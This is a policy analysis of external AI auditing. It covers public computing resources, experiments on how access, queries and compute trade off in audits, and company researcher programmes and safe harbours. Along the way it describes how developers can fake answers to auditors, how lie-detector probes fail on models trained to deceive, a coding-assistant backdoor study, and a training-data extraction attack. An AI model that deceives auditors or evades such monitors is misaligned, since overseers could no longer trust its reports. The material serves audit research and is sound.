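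The academic centres have since added newer machines. The January 2026 list includes 1,360 H100-generation GPUs at five centres, although NAIRR projects share them with other users. The sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours would occupy all 80 of Purdue University's H100s for 26 days. Texas is building a much larger academic system, part of a facility costing about $457 million, which NSF expected to enter service in fiscal year 2027.

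*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that the pilot had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way by April 2025. These figures do not give a rejection rate, because some requests may still have been waiting for a decision. They also do not show how many projects got less computing time than they asked for. By September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects.

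#### The operations centre

On September 1, 2026, NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports an award of $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single national portal, train and support users, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and take over functions from the pilot.

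NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out paying the centre to buy or run the machines that researchers use, to do research itself, or to hold competitions to fund new resources. The centre gets $7 million a year, about an eighth of the lowest amount the task force proposed for an operator. The centre's job is not identical to the proposed operator's, because separately funded teams will continue to run parts of the pilot at first. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months.

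The larger shortfall is in the resources themselves, for which the task force wanted $2.25 billion. A better portal does little for researchers if the machines it connects them to have no free capacity.

### How many projects test AI systems

NSF has presented NAIRR allocations by field of science, which does not separate out work on safety, auditing or trustworthiness. Anyone estimating that work's share of allocations has to rely on indirect evidence.

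The NAIRR Pilot's stated priorities have broadened. Its first call for proposals, in 2024, emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". Even then, the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) describes projects ranging from AI safety and deepfake detection to medical diagnosis. By January 2026 the programme had six focus areas. Interpretability, security and trust appeared in only one of them, which also covered AI methods for scientific discovery.

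The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates that about 10% to 15% of NSF's AI grant funding from 2018 to 2022 went to trustworthy AI, a category that includes interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. The estimate relies on random samples of 100 grant abstracts a year, and because it measures funding, it is only a rough guide to how NAIRR divides its computing time. If NAIRR follows the same pattern, most of its computing time goes to other research, and tests of audit methods get only part of the 10% to 15%.

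Two of the five projects featured in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* are of direct use to people who test AI systems. One is NDIF. In the other, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to see whether someone could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output still looked normal. The remaining three concern farm pests, cancer treatment and whether AI can untie knots in a simulation. NSF selected the five for publicity, so they don't show what share of all NAIRR projects is useful for such testing.

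### Britain, Europe and California

| Scheme | Capacity | Who may use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation, shared with other users, plus older machines and company contributions | Researchers and educators at US-based organisations | Pilot since January 2024; operations centre announced September 2026 |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia GPUs in Bristol (Isambard-AI) and about 1,000 Intel GPUs in Cambridge (Dawn) | UK researchers, public bodies and smaller companies | Isambard-AI fully launched July 2025; government plans a twentyfold expansion by 2030 |
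| EU AI factories | 19 sites in 16 countries; the largest machine, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs | Mainly start-ups and smaller companies; researchers also have their own calls | Sites chosen between December 2024 and October 2025; some use existing supercomputers, others depend on new ones |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Still to be settled | A 2025 law calls for a plan by January 1, 2027, if the legislature provides funds |

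The number of GPUs is a poor guide to how much testing each scheme supports. Jupiter has more than four times as many Nvidia processors as Isambard-AI, but the EU set up its AI factories mainly to help European companies build and use AI. A start-up developing a chatbot fits that purpose better than a researcher measuring how often audits of chatbots fail.

Britain has connected public computing with testing more directly. When the government created its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the national computing resource. The institute also has agreements with leading companies to test their models, which give it access that most academics lack. This arrangement strengthens one government body but does not in itself help outsiders check its methods.

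California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud for safe and equitable AI. The law describes the cloud in general terms and does not reserve any of it for checking what the developers publish.

### What public computing can and cannot check

Public computing is limited as a way to hold AI companies to account because it does not give researchers access to the model weights and training data that companies keep private. A researcher with 10,000 GPUs still cannot run GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic do not release, or search the models' training data. Outsiders can pay to query these models, and companies sometimes provide free credits, but deeper access requires permission.

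Computing time is more useful for testing audit methods on open models, and these tests can need only a modest amount. A 10,000-GPU-hour study of twenty hiring models would use less than 1% of what 136 GPUs can supply in a year, and could measure an audit's error rates before regulators require that audit. Many tests need much less, since anyone can download the AuditBench models and try a new tool on a few of them.

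If most new public computing capacity goes to weather, medicine and engineering, doubling that capacity might do almost nothing for auditors. This makes it harder to argue for a general expansion on grounds of accountability. Most academics in the survey did not name compute as their main constraint, which also weakens the argument.

Reserving computing time for this work would be more direct. INCITE, a programme that gives researchers time on US Department of Energy supercomputers, offers a precedent, as it keeps 10% of its allocatable time for people within ten years of their doctorate. OLCF (2026), which runs one of the supercomputing centres involved, reports 143 proposals in the latest round, asking for more than 141 million node-hours (a node is one machine within a supercomputer).

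If NAIRR set aside 10% of its 1,360 newer GPUs for tests of accountability mechanisms, those GPUs could supply up to about 1.2 million GPU-hours a year, enough for more than 100 experiments of the size described above. Other users would lose that time, and enough qualified teams might not apply, given the shortage of skilled testers that Anthropic described to NTIA. NSF could find out whether they would, while taking little time from other users, by reserving a much smaller share for a year and publishing how many good proposals it received.

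## How far access, queries and computing power can replace one another

A company that refuses to show an auditor its model's internals might still agree to answer more queries, and an auditor with few queries might learn more from them by using a better method of analysis. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested such trades in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by simulating three kinds of audit with different amounts of access, queries and computing power. Extra queries helped a great deal in measuring a model's bias, but no number of queries they tried exposed faked answers when the auditor saw only the model's final decisions.

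### How the experiments work

The researchers first choose a property to audit, such as bias, and a score for how well an auditor measures it. They then train a probe, which in this study is a small neural network that serves as the auditor. The probe takes whatever the auditor can get from the model, which may be only the model's answers, and estimates the property. The researchers train the probe on some examples with known correct answers and keep others to test it.

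Next, the researchers pick several amounts of each resource and train a probe for every combination. The fairness experiment had five levels of access, four query counts and five probe sizes, and they ran each of the 100 combinations 64 times. They also try different probe designs where they can, so that a poor design does not make a resource look useless.

The last step is to draw curves of equal audit quality, like the contour lines on a map. Suppose an auditor who sees only outputs needs 100 queries to reach a certain accuracy, and one who also sees the internals needs 40. Both combinations are on the same curve, so access to the internals replaces 60 queries at that level of accuracy. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't reduce the number of queries needed.

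The lowest level of access in this study is the model's final answer. Higher levels add the probabilities or raw score behind that answer, then the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. "Data" means the number of queries, not the model's training data. In the fairness experiment, an auditor sends these queries during the audit. In the other two, the queries supply the labelled examples that train a detector, which then judges one answer at a time.

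"Compute" here means the number of parameters in the probe. It leaves out the computing power needed to run the audited model, which can be much greater. To read Llama 3.3's activations, for example, the researchers needed at least two processors with 80 GB of memory each, however small the probe was.

### Measuring a fairness gap

The fairness gap is the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

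gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

For a model that answers yes or no, the average prediction is the share of yeses. A hiring tool that puts forward 30% of men and 21% of women therefore has a gap of 0.09.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for treating the two groups differently and penalising others for it, to produce a wide range of gaps. The probe estimated the gap for each model it had not trained on, using that model's responses to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. The score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimates and the true gaps.

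For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These results fit the argument of *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Cen also co-wrote, that an auditor can learn a good deal from outputs alone. The outputs contain the information the auditor needs because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs.

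What limits the auditor is sampling error. If an auditor sends *m* queries for each group and the groups' true yes rates are p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/m + p₂(1 − p₂)/m)

With yes rates near one half and 50 queries per group, the square root is 0.10 and the margin is about 0.20. An auditor who measured a gap of 0.09 could not rule out a true gap of zero or one of 0.29. A perfectly fair model would still show a gap of about 0.08 on average, because the absolute value makes every chance difference positive.

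Reaching a margin of 0.02 takes about 4,800 queries per group, or 9,600 in total, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. These queries would cost about $144 at the Claude Opus 4.5 prices and question lengths used earlier. A company's limit on queries may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a fairness audit of a chatbot than the price of the queries.

The benefit of a larger probe is less convincing. An auditor can count the yeses in each group and subtract, which takes almost no computing power. The probe had to learn to do something similar from examples. In the main version of the experiment, 100 queries gave it an input of 5,450 numbers, so the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide to stay near their parameter limit. Some of the gain attributed to computing power probably came from widening these layers, which an auditor using simple arithmetic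 would not need to do.

### How a developer can game an audit

More queries reduce sampling error only if the system gives the auditor the same answers it gives users. A company can otherwise engage in fairwashing, which means making a system look fair to an auditor while it stays unfair to its users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that auditors usually have to notify a company before an audit, which gives it a chance to prepare. Suppose an auditor queries the hiring tool above about 50 men and 50 women, and the tool would accept 15 men and 10 women. The company can close the gap by changing five of the answers it gives the auditor, while leaving its decisions about real applicants unchanged.

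In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The most effective ways to fake the answers adapted standard methods for making a model fairer. They also cite two cases in which researchers found discrepancies at Meta, one in data the company had supplied and one in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study. Both discrepancies may have been unintentional.

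To catch a company that hides unfairness, the auditor can test it on a private set of cases whose correct answers are known, and flag it if it gets too many wrong. The set must stay private because a company that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 5,000, the unfairness a company could hide fell towards zero when the model's task was to judge whether a person was smiling, but some could still be hidden in the three other settings. Those tasks were harder, so even honest models made more mistakes, and the auditor had to tolerate more wrong answers.

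A company can also pass an audit honestly and then change the model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves if the company must keep its answers on the cases the auditor checked but may change all the others. For two groups of equal size, the gap can rise by:

increase = (N − B) / number of people in each group

Here B is the number of cases checked, and N is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool accepts 300 men and 210 women. The company could widen the gap by accepting the 700 rejected men and rejecting the 210 accepted women, so N is 910. If the auditor checks 100 cases, even the best possible 100, the company can still widen the gap by 0.81, from 0.09 to 0.90.

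This is a worst case, in which the company wants to be as unfair as possible and its model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tested ordinary models, the company had less room to cheat, but checking more cases still did not eliminate that room.

Sometimes the auditor never queries the model and relies on a sample of decisions that the company supplies. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, show how a company can choose a sample that passes the 0.80 ratio test and still resembles its full data. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Statistical tests can catch many such samples, but they require the full dataset, and an auditor who has only the sample can't make up for the missing data with more computing power.

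### Catching faked answers from a model's internals

Goyal and colleagues tested a form of cheating in which the developer receives one query and returns the model's response to another. For example, an auditor might ask about a woman the hiring tool rejects and get back the response for a similar applicant it accepts. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and made each substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar case with the opposite decision and about the same confidence.

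They scored the probes by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for membership inference, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

With only the model's decisions, the probes' AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries and parameters they had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer then added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The resulting average was only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance. More queries improved results up to about 100 per model, but extra parameters rarely helped beyond the smallest probes.

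The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details of the query that later layers discard, so the accepted applicant's activations don't match the CV the auditor sent. To hide the swap, a developer would have to invent activations that fit the real query and lead to the false decision, which is much harder than changing a "no" to a "yes". The experiment didn't test this, because its developer always passed on genuine activations from the wrong query.

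The value of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a simpler version, the researchers substituted the nearest case that had the opposite decision, without matching its confidence. The model's confidence in these cases tended to be low, and the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

An auditor who has the weights does not need a probe to catch this kind of swap, because they can run the query themselves and compare the answers. The remaining risk is that the company supplied weights that differ from those in its product. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) suggests comparing the answers the company gives the auditor with those from a second, trusted source, which requires no access to the model's internals. An auditor might, for instance, collect the second set of answers through ordinary customers' accounts.

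### Detecting lies in language models

The lie-detection experiment used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and Liars' Bench, a public collection of their honest and dishonest replies. Each model had to classify simple statements as true or false, sometimes with instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly without them. For example, when asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama replied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

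With only the text of 3,000 labelled transcripts, a small probe scored between 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. On average, giving it the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler method with no hidden layers of its own, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case.

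Goyal and colleagues conclude that extra transcripts do not, on average, fully replace access to a hidden layer. Their results for the largest probe show how much this varies between models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities only | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
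| Gemma 3 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without access to the hidden layer gave better results than 100 transcripts with it, and on Gemma the two were about equal. On Qwen, access to the hidden layer helped far more than the extra transcripts. An auditor who relied on the Gemma result to trade hidden-layer access on Qwen for more transcripts would give up too much.

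### Lies the probe has not met before

The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With all the transcripts and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind they had trained on to 0.67. In one of the three new tests, models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions from users who said they meant harm. In another, they picked a different answer to such questions from their usual one. In the third, they described their own character falsely, for instance as selfish. Llama's probes still scored 0.81 on the false self-descriptions, but on the wrong answers Llama's and Mistral's scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

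More access and more training data sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the wrong answers to hazardous questions, Llama's probes scored 0.57 with text and word probabilities but 0.49 with all the hidden layers. Extra training transcripts also slightly lowered the average score of probes that used hidden layers. One likely reason is that the probes learned to detect the instruction to deceive. The probes never received this instruction directly, but the models did, so it could have left traces in the models' activations. Those traces would be absent when a model lies without such an instruction.

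*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) supports this explanation. Its detectors scored 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models, but the models had been instructed to tell most of the lies in the test. Comparable detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies the models told without instructions. Such lies made up only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive replies, so the detectors' poor performance on them had little effect on the overall score.

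Some lie detectors also do worse on models trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute, scoring them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. The three detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities typically scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie. They scored 0.50 to 0.65 on 13 models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, even after the researchers refitted them to each model.

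A language model that read the suspects' written reasoning did best on those trained to lie, at 0.82. The comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Still, access to a model's reasoning may sometimes help an auditor more than access to its activations.

Cooney and colleagues also question whether earlier tests of this kind correctly labelled models as lying. A model trained to deny something may come to believe the denial or repeat it by rote, and it isn't lying in either case. They examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector that finds no lie in such a model may be right, but the test would still count its result as a miss.

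Training a separate probe for each kind of lie may help a little. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe designed for a given kind of deception was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Several kinds were easy to detect with many of the probes, which suggests that different lies share some signs.

### Limits of the equal-quality curves

The fairness and faked-answer experiments used classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters. Many of the probes were larger than the models they audited, whereas an outside auditor's probes would be smaller than a commercial language model. Testing larger models would take more computing power, but the main runs of all three experiments took about 3,700 GPU-hours, far less than the 50,000 in the sample NAIRR application.

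The curves also depend on the probes. Another method might achieve more with the same resources, so the curves may understate what an auditor can do. But the published contour charts show the best of 64 runs, picked by their scores on the test itself. This makes the results look better than a real auditor could expect, because the auditor would not know which run to trust. With text alone, for example, the small probe averaged 0.78 on Mistral, while its best run reached 0.81.

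These experiments tested access up to the model's activations, but not retraining the model or searching its training data, which were among the most useful techniques in the auditing games. The finding that hidden layers beyond the first add little to lie detection therefore does not show how much those other kinds of access are worth.

Drawing the curves also requires every level of access and the correct answers, so researchers have to use open models or build their own. Only the developer of a closed commercial model could draw the curves for it, and an auditor would then have to trust the developer's account of how much access the audit needs.

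Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, queries and computing power together for each kind of audit. For example, a regulator could guarantee fairness auditors 10,000 queries without giving them access to the model's internals. The auditors could then measure the fairness gap precisely, but the regulator would need another way to check that the company's answers were real.

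## Company access programmes and legal protection for researchers

Outsiders who want thousands of answers from a commercial model usually have to get them from the company that makes it. Anyone in a supported country can buy queries, and several companies give some researchers free queries. In both cases, the company's terms limit what testers may ask, and the company can close their accounts.

### What the programmes offer

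OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* and Cohere Labs' *Catalyst Grant Program* set out these terms:

| Programme | Who may apply | What it gives | Review and duration | Terms on use and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | People affiliated with a university or other research organisation; non-profits doing research | Up to $1,000 in credits for any public model | Review every three months; credits expire after a year | Normal usage policies; a separate publication policy |
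| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | $1,000 in credits for standard models, rarely more | Review on the first Monday of each month; no stated end date | Normal usage policy, with no exemption for red-teaming |
| Google Gemini Academic Program | Academics, including PhD students | Credits and higher rate limits | Monthly review; Google can withdraw access at its discretion | No publication terms stated |
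| Cohere Labs Catalyst Grants | Academic, civic and public-impact organisations | Credits | Rolling review; grantees can ask for more | Safety researchers must report vulnerabilities at once and share papers and data four weeks before publication |

The company picks the recipients in each programme. The credits pay for models that any customer can use, and none of the four programmes includes a model's weights or activations. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners. Its credits do not cover retraining Claude, which Anthropic offers only as a preview through Amazon's cloud. Google's page once advertised retraining and word probabilities to researchers. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt* (2026), a copy of the page from June 2026, mentions neither. Google may still offer them to some customers, but a researcher planning grey-box tests should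 check before applying.

At the Claude Opus 4.5 prices used earlier, a $1,000 credit pays for about 67,000 short questions, or nearly seven fairness audits of 9,600 queries each. It pays for only about 20 attempts at a 100-step agent task, or about 140 with a discount on reread text. A test with five attempts at each of 200 such tasks would need about seven credits even with the discount.

Researchers may also wait months for credits. Someone who applies to OpenAI in April gets a decision after the June review and the credits four to six weeks later. A researcher who then moves to another university can't transfer the credits and has to apply again.

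Anthropic is more generous to people who use its models for science. The University of British Columbia's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) lists a maximum award of $20,000 in that programme, which is mainly for biology. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes free access for 100,000 academics, also for scientific work rather than for testing the model.

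Companies also pay outsiders who find faults. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, which covers attacks such as hidden text on a web page that takes over a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for them. For its *Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI selects the testers, who sign a confidentiality agreement. Bounties work well for finding individual faults, but they reward only successful attacks. A researcher measuring how often a safeguard fails also needs a record of the attempts it stopped.

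### The risks of testing without permission

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the testing that exposes serious faults. A fairness audit that submits ordinary CVs is unlikely to break such terms. But a tester who asks a chatbot for hate speech to see whether it refuses may break them, because the tester sends the same prompts as someone who wants hate speech.

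The most likely penalty is account suspension. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so readers cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed that Midjourney's image generator could closely copy existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked suspended users' credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

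Anthropic acts when an organisation's prompts exceed a set rate of violations, and it advises research programmes with many members to share one account. A single red-teamer's tests could therefore cause everyone in the programme to lose access, including people working on something harmless.

Lawsuits are a less likely but more serious risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or exceeds the access it has authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second ground, holding that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a system that are off limits to them. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not enough. The court did not decide whether a contract alone can make information off limits, so a tester who breaches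 a company's terms of service might still be liable.

The same law carries criminal penalties. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw. A study of whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice does not clearly fit this definition. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

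Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from computer security and social media research. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's response to the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI did not sue over this, but the accusation shows that a developer may describe unwelcome testing as hacking.

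### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which include software. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. Security researchers have one, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes in a summary of the Longpre paper. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for another covering "trustworthiness" research on outputs that are biased or sexually explicit or that infringe copyright.

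The researchers did not get the exemption from section 1201 that they had sought for AI security research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the trustworthiness of AI is important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. NTIA, which advises the office on exemptions, had taken a different view. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, according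 to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Perlmutter's reasoning is persuasive on the most common problem, losing an account, because an exemption from section 1201 would not have made Midjourney restore Southen's. But researchers whose tests do bypass a technical lock still face some risk, because they cannot cite an exemption if a company sues.

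For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* on October 28, 2026 that it intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review. AI researchers have no exemption to renew, so they would need a new or expanded one. The office has sorted requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

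### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies solve the problem by making two voluntary commitments to people who test their systems in good faith. Both would cover any fault in the system, including outputs that the usage policy normally forbids.

The legal commitment is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under the anti-hacking law, give up any claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would state that the research was in good faith. The company could not waive criminal law, so a tester who prompted an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material could still face prosecution. Longpre and colleagues want governments to cover such cases with clear guidelines or legislation.

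Under the technical commitment, which concerns accounts, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, would not restrict research because the findings might hurt its interests, and would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting the service, and stop and report it if they came across other people's data. They would also have to report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

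Under the proposal, the company would not make the final decision on whether a researcher had met these conditions. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but both reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith.

Independent reviewers could vet researchers in advance or review suspensions afterwards. In the first arrangement, a university, a non-profit or the NAIRR would do the vetting and give researchers access through its own account keys. That organisation would be responsible for any misuse, which the company could trace through the key. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A company could undermine this arrangement by choosing only a few friendly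 partners, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that the NAIRR help choose the partners.

The other arrangement is an appeal against account suspension. Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 2,000 requests for hate speech in Kiswahili, to test whether its safeguards work as well as in English, and an automatic system suspends the account. The researcher would submit the study plan, the prompts and any faults already reported. Ideally, someone outside the company would check them against published criteria, and the company would give a reasoned decision by a fixed date. If the work was in good faith, the company would reopen the account. Registering the plan in advance would make it harder for someone caught misusing a model to claim afterwards that they were doing research.

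### What companies have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers disclosed what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

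In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, make limited exceptions to their terms, and support researchers whom others sue. The safe harbour covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters, mentioned Anthropic only as a customer, and included no commitment on suspended accounts.

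Companies have done much less on the technical commitment. OpenAI lets researchers appeal against a suspension through its own help centre. Anthropic can exempt researchers from its usage policy if they already work closely with one of its employees, who has to start an internal approval process. It directs others who study jailbreaks to its bug bounty. Neither arrangement provides the independent review that Longpre and colleagues asked for.

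Anthropic's policy on reporting vulnerabilities also suits much AI research poorly. According to CyberScoop, the policy requires good-faith testing to have the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and testers may do only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. A researcher measuring how often an audit method misses a fault has a different purpose and must repeat the test many times. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

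In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues favour narrower protection. They would make safe harbours conditional on following established good practice, and they warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. Such conditions suit professional auditors better than artists or journalists, who may not know that practice.

### Reporting a flaw

Researchers who have legal protection still need to know where to send a finding and how much to publish. In 2025, Longpre and more than thirty co-authors addressed this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which adapts the system that software companies use for reporting security bugs. Their definition of a flaw includes bias and unsafe advice as well as security holes.

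The process starts with a standard form. The researcher records which system and version showed the flaw, when and in what setting it occurred, and which of the company's policies it appears to violate, along with how severe and common it is and whom it affects. If the flaw has already hurt someone, the researcher adds when, where and how. If not, the researcher supplies examples, the materials needed to reproduce them, and a statistical argument that the flaw recurs.

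The statistics matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A developer who tries a reported prompt once and gets a safe answer has learned little about a flaw that appears in 5% of attempts, yet that flaw would appear about 50,000 times in a million uses. OpenAI's requirement that certain attacks work at least half the time makes reports easier to check, but it would exclude such a flaw.

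Next, the report goes to the developer's disclosure programme, which, according to the paper, should accept all these kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. Staff try to reproduce the flaw, judge how urgent it is, and look for a fix. Meanwhile, the researcher keeps the details confidential for an agreed time.

The last stage is to coordinate with everyone else the flaw affects. An attack that works on one company's model may work on others, and thousands of businesses may have built products on the same model. The paper proposes a central body that would pass each report to the developers, product makers and public agencies that need it, so that the researcher does not have to find them all. The researcher publishes once the recipients have had time to respond.

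Parts of the disclosure process already work without a central body. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output passages from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI at the end of August, waited 90 days, and published in November. OpenAI now gives people who report security flaws credit in its published advisories if they ask for it. But companies' rules differ, so a researcher who found one flaw in several models could face Cohere's rules on immediate reporting and four weeks' notice, Anthropic's request to coordinate timing, and a confidentiality agreement from OpenAI's biology bounty.

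The process is less helpful when a researcher finds a fault in an audit method. If a standard bias audit misses a third of biased hiring tools, the researcher needs to tell the auditors who use it, the regulators who rely on it and the tools' makers. A central body could pass on such a report, but only if its remit covered audits as well as AI systems.

### The case for company discretion

One good reason for companies to want control over who gets access and protection is that people who intend harm can pose as researchers. OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine to prevent fraud. For some biology research it also requires institutions to have safeguards against misuse by their own staff and to report any suspected breach within 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

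Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour would protect only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so it would not help criminals. They add that refusing protection mainly deters honest testers, who work under their own names and depend on their accounts, while criminals investigate the same weaknesses anyway.

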